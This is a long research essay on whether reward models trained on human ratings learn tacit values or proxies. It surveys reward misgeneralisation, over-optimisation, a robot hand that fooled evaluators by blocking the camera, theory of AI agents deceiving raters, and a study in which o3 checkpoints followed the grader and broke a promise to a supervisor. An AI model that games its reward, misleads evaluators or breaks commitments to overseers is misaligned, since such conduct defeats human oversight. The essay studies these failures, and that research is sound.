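In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the worse agent above the better one, so the worse agents had not simply failed to learn. In Feeding, it gave the worse agent 277 points and the better one 124, while the true formula gave them −27 and 129.

The feeding robot example is almost the same as the three-ride one. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A sensible reward for position is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like $-d$. The two are identical while the spoon is in front of the face, and most training runs approached from there. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −10 and $-d$ is +10, so the agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

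Distance to the mouth is part of good feeding, but the network generalized this proxy wrongly. Jerk is probably part of comfort in the same way, and an engineer could not solve the problem by deleting jerk from the log.

The Reacher arm failed by folding up and spinning very fast, and the reason was flimsier. In the training runs, high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave them a small positive weight. Spinning pushed the speeds so far beyond anything in the data that this small weight produced a large score. The same network correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a successful reach, so a test on ordinary runs would not have revealed the problem.

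Tien and colleagues then varied which features the network received as input. In Reacher, joint angles and speeds play no part in the true reward, and removing distractor features like these greatly improved the agent. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the problem came from a feature that does affect the true reward.

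They also made the simulated rater less reliable, for example by flipping one label in ten or by skipping pairs in which both runs were poor. At these data sizes the agents did much worse while test accuracy stayed high, although random mistakes ought to average out over enough comparisons. Some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and performance. Both results could hold if accuracy separates bad reward functions from decent ones but is of little use for ranking the best.

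Hiding a cause from the reward network did even more damage. When the network in Feeding had no information about the food, the resulting agent succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network had it. The figure for the same task was 60% in the main test, so the size of the failure depends heavily on the set-up. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward fed the person 99% of the time without any information about the food, so the agent didn't need that information to do the task, but the reward network needed it to learn what the task was. A car's log that leaves out how close the lorries were might cause the same problem, even if the car could drive well without recording it.

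The researchers tried to improve the agent on the Itch Scratching task with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and an input with all the relevant facts and no distractors. None of these worked. The agent improved sharply only when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. A scratch counts only if the robot makes contact, uses limited force and has moved since the last contact. Comfort may well depend on a similar combination of conditions. If people cannot put that combination into words, nobody can supply the missing input, because writing it would amount to stating the value.

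Every label came from a known formula, so the experiments test the learners but not human recognition. Confused raters cannot explain the failures, but the experiments also cannot show whether people's judgements contain cues that would have kept the network from failing. The comparisons in the main test were also all made before the agents trained. In the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, people would have seen the spoon behind the head and rated it lower.

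### The same failure with newer methods

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. A program labelled runs with the larger cube as better. In the training data for picking up a cube, the researchers deliberately made the larger one always red, so colour was a perfect proxy for size. They then swapped the colours so that the larger cube was blue.

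The accuracy of a reward function trained on camera images fell from 83% to 17%, and from 100% to 5% in a version of the task where the robot pulled the cube. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had clearly learned colour. In experiments without images, increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the standard methods only marginally.

Another of their results is more favourable to ratings. When the network received a numerical description of the scene instead of images, the same standard method scored 54% on picking after the colour swap, but between 83% and 99% on pushing, placing and pulling. Colour had predicted the labels perfectly for these three tasks too, and the labels gave the network no reason to prefer size, but it mostly learned size anyway. Many functions fit the same data, so the data cannot rule out a proxy, but it doesn't follow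 that the learner will settle on one. Whether it does depends on the form of the input, the network and the training, and the sceptic needs separate evidence about each.

Hwang and colleagues reduced the failure by attaching a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". This works when people can state their reasons, but a passenger who can't put her standard into words has none to give, and if she makes one up, she may cite the brakes.

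Researchers have run similar tests on text, using human judgements. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for the random seeds used in training. The models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time. Training a language model against one of the reward models made the reward models disagree further.

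So human labels are also consistent with many reward functions. Some of the disagreement among reward models was arbitrary, and combining several models helped with it. But all of the models shared other errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that training models with different random seeds does not guarantee that they will make different errors.

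These shared errors are the best evidence from human judgements that learners settle on proxies, because the length of a summary is very easy to measure. But the errors don't show where the proxy came from. If the people who judged the summaries also overrated long ones, the reward models had learned their judgements correctly.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers often collect chatbot preferences opportunistically, from users who write a question and then choose between two answers to it. Because the same user does both, the kind of question can also be correlated with the standard for judging the answers, which makes their effects hard to separate.

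### When the score rises and the quality falls

Tien and colleagues compared agents at the end of training. Other researchers have tracked agents during training and usually found over-optimisation, in which the true reward improves at first, levels off, and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. Paying people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its scores, the gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language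 model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the small model reduce it. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, $d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$.

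Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model made little difference to over-optimisation. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early. When Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots, the robots exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

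The fall in the gold score is more telling than the slowdown before it. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. Choosing whatever has the highest learned score then selects partly for lucky errors, so the true score rises more slowly than the learned one, but it never stops rising. Gao and colleagues show that its expected share of the increase is

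$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true score and $Z$ the error. The gold score did fall, so this simple kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. A proxy that parts from the value outside the rated range would produce such a fall. The jerk formula, for example, could be most wrong about the very smoothest rides an agent can find. But a falling curve alone doesn't identify the proxy, or show that there is a single one.

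By September 2026 researchers had a clearer idea of how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Beyond a certain point, more training brings no further improvement unless the amount of data also grows, and the amount of data has to grow exponentially to keep up. Their experiments ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000. That is 500 times as many, but it raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

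The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold scores across the settings Aouad and colleagues tested. A plain logarithm did almost as well and sometimes slightly better, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but growth is slow either way. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, so comparisons give no information about answers they did not include. Anyone who thinks ratings convey a tacit value will reject that assumption, because they expect the learner to generalise to unrated cases. Still, Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth when they tested real networks, which can generalise, on new prompts. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and left a test with human preferences to future work.

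The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects mixed results. Larger reward models hold up better under optimisation, but more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward function more. An engineer who upgrades both the reward model and the driving software therefore cannot assume that the car will tailgate less.

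### Comfort and fairness

No one appears to have published an experiment showing that an agent trained on ratings of comfort or fairness learned low jerk or equal splits instead. For these two values, the sceptic's case rests on analogy with the examples of spoons, cubes and summaries.

Researchers commonly write the proxy into the reward themselves. The comfort setting in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the square of the jerk from the car's reward, and adds terms for the following gap and the time to a possible collision. An agent trained this way drives smoothly because its designers penalised jerk. Many designs have no term for the gap. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), driving research has no established standard for comfort, only one of the reviewed papers counted the gap towards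 it, and nine left comfort out. A hand-written reward can therefore favour smooth tailgating as easily as a learned reward can.

The same goes for dividing resources. *DECAF* (2025) trains groups of agents to share resources fairly, and its main experiments define unfairness as the variance between the agents' outcomes. This formula equates fairness with equal shares, so it involves no human judgement for a learner to misread. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had language models play the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. The models often showed a strong preference for fair splits, but their behaviour changed considerably with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The models' training had included much besides fairness ratings, so the result can't show what such ratings would teach.

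*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier reward model for changing lanes, trained on people's preferences between pairs of manoeuvres. When Muslimani and colleagues taught their racing agents to drive aggressively or timidly, they let the learner adjust only the weights of features relevant to the style. That prevents the learner from relying on an unexpected proxy, but also from finding a part of the value that the researchers had not thought of. Finding such parts is the reason for using ratings to teach a tacit value.

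The closest direct case comes from robots that move among people. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues showed people overhead videos of robots crossing rooms, each with a description of the robot's errand. The raters scored each run on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". After dropping raters who were inconsistent or far from the group's average, the researchers had 4,402 scored runs from 22 people and trained a neural network to predict the scores.

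The network's inputs include the robot's speed and acceleration, its distance from the nearest person and the time to a possible collision. Any of these could become a proxy for considerate behaviour. For instance, a robot that learned to maximise distance might wait in a corner until everyone had left. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that others could use the network to train robots, but they did not do this themselves. So far, their evidence for the network is mainly its error on test data, comparisons with hand-written measures and its scores for typical scenes. The reward function for the feeding robot also did well on test data, and its fault became apparent only after an agent had trained on it.

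## The case that what is learned is the rater's verdict, errors included

The people who scored those robot videos watched from above, and none of them stood in the room as the robot went by. Suppose the network correctly predicted their score for every possible run, including runs unlike any in its training data. It would no longer be a proxy for their scores, but it would still model how people score a robot seen from the ceiling. Someone standing in the room might have scored the same run differently.

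The verdict departs from the value wherever something matters that raters cannot see, feel, remember or work out in the time they have.

### The hand in front of the camera

The robot hand that fooled its judges was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that it learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a video shot from one angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The evaluators approved, the reward function learned to predict their approval, and the agent kept repeating the behavior.

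Fresh comparisons might have corrected the feeding robot's behaviour, because nobody had rated a spoon behind the head. With the hand, people did see the new behaviour, and they liked it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The thick white lines that the team added to the scene did help, because they made depth easier to judge.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the simulated robot tasks in the same project. The standard versions penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but they removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. That was sensible for a benchmark, since it would be odd to test people's judgements against something they couldn't observe. But the owner of a real robot may care about worn-out motors, and video comparisons would convey very little about that wear.

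### What a perfect learner would learn

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into mathematics. A person sees observations $O(\vec s)$ of a run $\vec s$, forms a belief $B$ about which run actually took place, and judges by the return she expects under that belief. If $G$ is the true return and each run always produces the same observations, a learner with unlimited comparisons arrives at

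$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'}B(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s\,')$$

plus some constant. An agent trained on this function maximises how good its runs look. The assumptions are kind to the rater, too. Her values are right, her noise is well behaved, and she errs only about what happened.

A rater scores rides in a car from video that doesn't show sway. She would give an ordinary-looking ride 8 if it didn't sway and 3 if it did. She thinks one in five of these rides sways, so she scores each of them $0.8\times8+0.2\times3=7$. She also knows that the car never sways when it moves very slowly.

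| Ride | Worth to the passenger | Score from the video |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, normal speed | 8 | 7 |
| Swaying, normal speed | 3 | 7 |
| Steady, at a crawl | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The agent will crawl, because 7.5 is higher than 7, even though a steady ride at normal speed is worth more. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. If crawling isn't an option, the agent gains nothing by keeping steady. If a swaying car arrives slightly sooner, its video score rises a little while the ride is worth about five points less, which they call deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues prove that an agent that is best by appearances but falls short of the true best must show at least one of these faults, and they cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead their evaluators.

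The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. She could then score the car correctly without watching it. Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic.

### Working back from the verdict

If the errors come from what raters believe, an engineer who knows those beliefs can try to correct the errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by modeling what the rater thinks happened and treating the score as a judgment of that instead of what really happened.

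Suppose some videos also show a glass of water trembling on the dashboard. On seeing it, the rater puts the chance of sway at one half, and she gives those rides 5.5. Let $a$ be the worth of a steady ride and $b$ the worth of a swaying one:

$$0.8a+0.2b=7\qquad 0.5a+0.5b=5.5$$

The solution is $a=8$ and $b=3$. The engineer has learned how bad swaying is, even though the rater was never certain that any ride swayed. Without the glass, there is one equation with two unknowns. The true values satisfy it, but so do $a=7$ and $b=7$, which would make sway harmless. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for comparisons. If the rater's beliefs are known, the comparisons determine the return except for a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is sometimes zero and sometimes large enough to let an agent do arbitrarily badly.

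The engineer's estimate of the rater's beliefs need not be perfect. If he wrongly thought that she put the chance of sway in the ordinary videos at one in ten, he would get about 7.4 and 3.6 and would still infer that sway is bad. But if she never considered sway in any of the videos, her scores contain no information about it. Tacit values add a further difficulty, because a rater who cannot explain a 3 may be just as unable to report what she believed about the car's motion when she gave it.

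The 2025 paper also considers a simpler remedy for cases in which the raters' only handicap is a restricted view. The engineer trains the reward function only on what the raters saw. Otherwise, if the network reads the car's accelerometer while the raters watch video, it will learn not to penalize sway, even when the log clearly records it. A network restricted to the video can't learn that. In theory it might later apply what it has learned to full records, but this seems difficult for a comfort model trained without accelerometer data.

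### Watching from above, standing nearby, remembering

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rater's position affects ratings of robots that pass pedestrians. In virtual reality, 24 people experienced the same robot paths from overhead, as a pedestrian whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and as one whom it passed at 2.53 metres. They rated the robot on seven-point scales for disturbance (words such as "scary" and "creepy") and sociability ("friendly", "trustworthy").

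Across the robot behaviours tested, disturbance ratings averaged about 2.3 from overhead and 2.7 for the near pedestrian, a statistically significant difference. Sociability ratings averaged about 4.0 and 3.7. Both differences are modest, and the one in sociability could be due to chance.

A gap in the averages misleads a learner only if the view changes which behaviour looks better. If people on the ground simply added half a point of disturbance to every path, the best path would be the same from both positions. But one result suggests that the view can change which behaviour looks better. In one version the robot slowed down and nodded its head at the participant as it approached. From overhead, sociability averaged 3.99 both with and without the nod. For the near pedestrian, the nod raised it from 3.50 to 4.48. Presumably a nod is hard to make out from above. The study is small and the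 test of the nod had no correction for multiple comparisons, but a reward function trained on these overhead scores would not have favoured nodding.

Checks on agreement between raters, like the one Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used, don't solve this. They remove careless scores, but not an error that all the raters make because they judge from the same position. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) adds another step between experience and label. Its online participants watched top-down videos and rated how competent they thought the robot had seemed to the person following it.

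There is some evidence on the other side. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) had people do assembly work with a robot, either in a laboratory or in a simulation with a fixed camera. Ratings of how much the robot disrupted their work averaged 2.5 in the laboratory and 2.0 in the simulation, not a significant difference. One item, about whether the robot's movement made them uncomfortable, came close to significance, probably because bodily discomfort is hard to convey on a screen.

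Memory limits even raters who sat in the car. In *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort*, Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat (2022) argue that ratings during a drive are more informative than ratings afterwards, which depend on what people remember and cover the whole session at once. In one of their simulator studies, 24 people called out a number from −5 to +5 when they heard a beep at each of 24 points along the road. They also gave an overall rating at the end, but the paper leaves those ratings out, so it doesn't show how much memory changes the verdict.

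Ratings during the ride clearly help a learner, because a single score for twenty minutes doesn't show which moment earned it, and 24 scores narrow that down. But a passenger waiting for the next beep may notice things she would have missed with her phone in her hand. If her scores during the ride average +3 and she then gives the whole ride −1, the engineer has to decide which of the two he meant by comfort.

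### Reading a path off a picture

Raters may also have all the relevant information and fail to put it together. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, took 151 difficult road scenes from a Waymo dataset. Annotators saw camera images covering one second, with an expert driver's future path and one from driving software drawn on them. They had to say whether the software's path added a threat that the expert's did not, and could answer "not sure".

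Five people, three of them researchers on the project, labelled the scenes for one driving program. The researchers' labels had a 79% overlap and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two outsiders were less consistent. Sun and colleagues say the outsiders had trouble reconstructing the motion from the projected paths, and therefore had trouble anticipating what would happen next.

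This is weaker evidence against outsiders than it sounds. Two of the three researchers also produced noisy labels at first, much like the outsiders', and improved once the instructions included more examples. The outsiders never got that training, and Sun and colleagues say the result doesn't show that the outsiders couldn't label reliably. The examples also taught annotators which risks to count, so their agreement of 0.71 partly reflects a standard the team had already chosen.

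The dataset includes a human-feedback metric, the Rater Feedback Score, which depends heavily on how close a planned path lies to paths that people have rated. It was a poor substitute for the direct labels, since 40% of the paths in even the highest-scoring group added a threat. Some of these errors seem to come from the raters' verdicts. In one scene, a path with the top rating of 10 fails to yield to a cyclist for whom the expert yields. Other errors come from the formula, whose distance calculation can fail on sharp curves. For this reason, one path that headed for the edge of the road still got a 10. The published figures don't separate how much of the 40% comes from the raters and how much from the formula.

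Sun and colleagues also report that their labels identify much the same hard scenes for different driving programs, with an overlap of 73%, compared with 25% for the worst tenth of scenes by Rater Feedback Score. That comparison overstates the labels' advantage, because they flagged about half the scenes for one of the programs, and sets that large overlap a good deal by chance.

### Agents that follow the grader

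Both the reward function and the agent trained on it can learn the rater's verdict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for language models that do what they expect their grader to reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from a well-behaved one by watching it.

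The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one thing and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

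*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. The conflicting preferences at first concerned harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

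In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

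Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

This is evidence about comfort and fairness only by analogy. The graders were automated, the tasks involved code, and a small network that steers a car probably has nothing like a belief about who is scoring it. But the paper's point about correcting proxies also applies to ratings. The usual way to keep a model from learning a proxy is to add training cases in which the proxy and the value disagree. A model can learn from a low score for a smooth ride with a half-second gap that comfort isn't just low jerk. It can't learn from scores based on the same video that comfort differs from what video raters say, because those raters supply the comfort labels too. Teaching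 it that difference requires a rater who is better placed to judge comfort.

### Where the verdict may be the value

One can reply that comfort is a passenger's own feeling, not a hidden fact about the ride that she detects more or less well. Peng and colleagues quote a definition of it as a pleasant, subjective state that comes from confidence and "an apparently safe vehicle operation", so the car only has to seem safe. By this definition, the passenger who was looking at her phone when the car coasted through the amber light had a comfortable ride, and a learner that predicts a high score for it has made no mistake about comfort. The car was still dangerous, which is a reason to test safety separately rather than rely on comfort ratings to cover it.

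The reply works well for what a passenger feels during the ride, but not for what she remembers a week later or for the score given by someone who watched on a screen. It also doesn't help with the robot hand, because appearing to grasp an object isn't the same as grasping it.

It also covers only the person in the car. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, interviewed 161 people before and after a ride on an automated shuttle in Dunedin, Florida. Abrupt braking raised more concern about driving near the shuttle than about riding in it or walking near it. A car that learns only from its passengers' comfort would miss most of that concern.

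The reply mostly fails for fairness, because the raters may have a stake in the result. Suppose a system divides a bonus among 100 workers and asks each of them how fair the division was. Everyone gives an equal split a 6. Another split gives more to 70 workers, who rate it 8, and less to the other 30, who rate it 2. Its average is 6.2, so a reward function fitted to the average scores it higher than the equal split. Each worker may be sincere. But if one says the split was fair and another says it wasn't, they contradict each other, whereas two passengers who disagree about a ride can both be right about their own comfort.

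Modelling the workers' beliefs wouldn't solve the problem either. The workers may agree on every fact about who got what, and Lang and colleagues' correction assumes a single rater whose values stay fixed. The engineer could ask outsiders, who have nothing to gain, but they may see only the amounts, not who stayed late or covered for a sick colleague. Most of the people who know those details are sharing the money.

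## Whether human judgements contain more than stated criteria and simple formulas

Finding a well-placed rater is worthwhile only if her ratings contain something that a list of criteria would miss. Suppose an engineer writes down every criterion that passengers can name and scores each ride on all of them. If those scores predict the passengers' ratings as well as anything could, the ratings contain nothing that passengers can't put into words.

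Whatever stated criteria fail to explain in human ratings could reflect a tacit value, but it could also be noise, a bias the raters share, or a proxy nobody thought to list. Psychologists have been measuring this unexplained part of human judgements since the 1950s, and their best-known results favour the sceptical view that it does not reflect tacit values.

### Formulas that outdo the people they copy

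Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied clinicians who judged from patients' scores on a personality test whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to reproduce the clinician's judgements as closely as possible. He did not use the correct diagnoses to fit these formulas, but they were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They were also more accurate on new patients when fitted to only a small set of cases.

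The formulas were more consistent than the clinicians, who might judge the same test scores differently on Monday and on Friday. The formulas dropped the clinicians' random errors but kept their general policy, including any consistent mistakes. In effect, these were small learned reward functions, although nobody trained an agent to maximise them.

Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, presented evidence that a formula can predict better than expert intuition even if it weights every predictor equally instead of fitting the weights to data. This applies to tasks that involve predicting one number from several others, such as a graduate student's later ratings from test scores and grades.

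These studies are evidence against the idea that expert judgement is too subtle for a formula. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people cannot state their standards, because the weights in the 1970 study came from the clinicians' judgements rather than their explanations of them. A passenger whose ratings follow a simple formula may be unable to state it, at least until the engineer shows it to her.

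### What a weighted sum leaves over

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of studies that used the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a person cannot see an outcome directly and has to judge it from a set of cues, as a doctor judges an illness from symptoms. The working paper covers 78 papers, 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements (the version published in 2008 counts 249 environments).

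Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcome and another to the person's judgements. The correlation between judgement and outcome, called achievement, then splits into two terms:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and its weighted sum, so it measures how predictable the outcome is. $R_s$ is the same correlation for the person's judgements. $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and the judgements that those sums don't predict.

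The first term is the accuracy that a weighted sum can account for, and the second is the remaining accuracy. If a judge departs from her own formula at random, her departures are unrelated to the outcome and $C$ is close to zero. $C$ is positive if she departs from it because she has noticed something relevant that the formula leaves out. It therefore measures skill that the formula doesn't capture.

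| Task environments | Achievement, $r_a$ | Accuracy of the judges' own formulas, $GR_e$ | Residual correlation, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Novice judges | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Expert judges | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Researchers supply the cues | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Judges find the cues themselves | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

On average, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79 and $R_s$ was 0.80. The first term was therefore 0.51, while the second was only 0.02. Nearly all of people's accuracy could therefore have come from a weighted sum, and a perfectly consistent copy of each judge would have been more accurate than the judge.

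But the average makes unmodelled skill look rarer than it probably is. Many of the experiments were laboratory tasks in which researchers gave people two or three numbers, and often the outcome was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, so there was nothing else to notice. Where a paper gave no value for $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero, which is reasonable for tasks like these, but we can learn little about passengers from it.

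In the few environments where judges had to find the cues for themselves, $C$ was 0.13. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were using information the researchers had not recorded. Among experts, $C$ was 0.17, which makes the second term about 0.06, or roughly an eighth of their accuracy. Replacing an expert with her own formula then improves accuracy very little, because the formula's greater consistency is roughly offset by the loss of her unmodelled skill. The clinicians with the personality tests also showed some of this skill, since their departures from their formulas tended to be in the right direction.

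Only 27 of the environments had expert judges, and the experts' tasks differed from the novices' in other ways. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, so their conclusions about which conditions matter may be wrong. A positive $C$ also does not show that the skill is tacit, because a doctor may have read something in the patient's notes and be able to say so.

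Nobody can compute $C$ for a passenger in the usual way, because comfort has no outcome to check against. $R_s$ alone isn't enough, because an average of 0.80 means the formula leaves 36% of the variation in people's judgements unexplained, and that can result either from carelessness or from following a complicated rule perfectly.

But the equation holds for any two sets of numbers, so a second round of ratings can replace the outcome. Suppose the passenger takes the same hundred rides twice, and the same weighted sum of logged quantities fits her ratings in each round with a correlation of 0.8. The formula accounts for a correlation of $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ between the two rounds. If the actual correlation is also 0.64, $C$ is zero and what the formula misses is noise. If it is 0.82, then $C=0.18/0.36=0.5$, so half of the variation that the formula misses is something she repeats. That repeated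 part might be a tacit standard, a steady bias, or a quantity the engineer forgot to log.

### Stories, patches and jokes

The largest study of what human judgements contain beyond stated criteria and simple formulas appeared in October 2026 and deals with text. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them, and organised them into 42 prediction tasks in software, mathematics, law, academic publishing, journalism, fiction and humour. They used decisions people had already made, such as accepting a paper, putting a story on a news site's front page or voting for a joke, rather than recruiting raters. About 16 million of the judgements are individual recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals such as likes.

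For each task, Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which texts people had preferred, using three methods. The strictest used only programs that check things such as whether a code change passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are structured. A less strict method added written rubrics, with a language model scoring each text on criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. For the third, which they call the full model, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters directly on the texts and people's preferences, with or without the rubric scores as extra input.

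They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The articulated share is how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the rubrics can match:

$$\text{articulated share}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rubrics}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them, programs and rubrics together reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the programs and rubrics account for $0.165/0.292$, or 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance. The other 43% comes from features of the text that the programs and rubrics don't capture.

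| What the models predict | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Articulated share | Full model, suspect cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page placement of news | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% | not tested |
| Agency replies to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% | 0.733 |
| Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% | 0.641 |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% | 0.578 |
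| Acceptance of code changes | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% | not tested |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | 0.773 |
| Votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% | 0.737 |

On a typical task in software, mathematics, journalism or law, rubrics captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. The gaps were largest in fiction and academic publishing, but they varied a good deal within each field. Expert lists of the year's best very short stories, for example, showed no gap.

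Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, and were surprised that rubrics did well on jokes, although programs did poorly. But one of the two strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", and a language model that can score a joke for virality has already learned a lot about what people pass on. Most of the knowledge needed to apply that criterion is therefore in the model acting as judge, not in the rubric. In the extreme case, a rubric containing only the question "is it funny?" would count as fully articulated. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. The programs are the fairer comparison for an engineer who wants a rule she can inspect, and for stories they capture only 37% of what the full model can predict.

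### Criteria that nobody had found

A sceptic could reply that the rubrics were bad. No expert in any of the fields wrote one for the study. Software proposed the criteria by comparing preferred texts with others, and the researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

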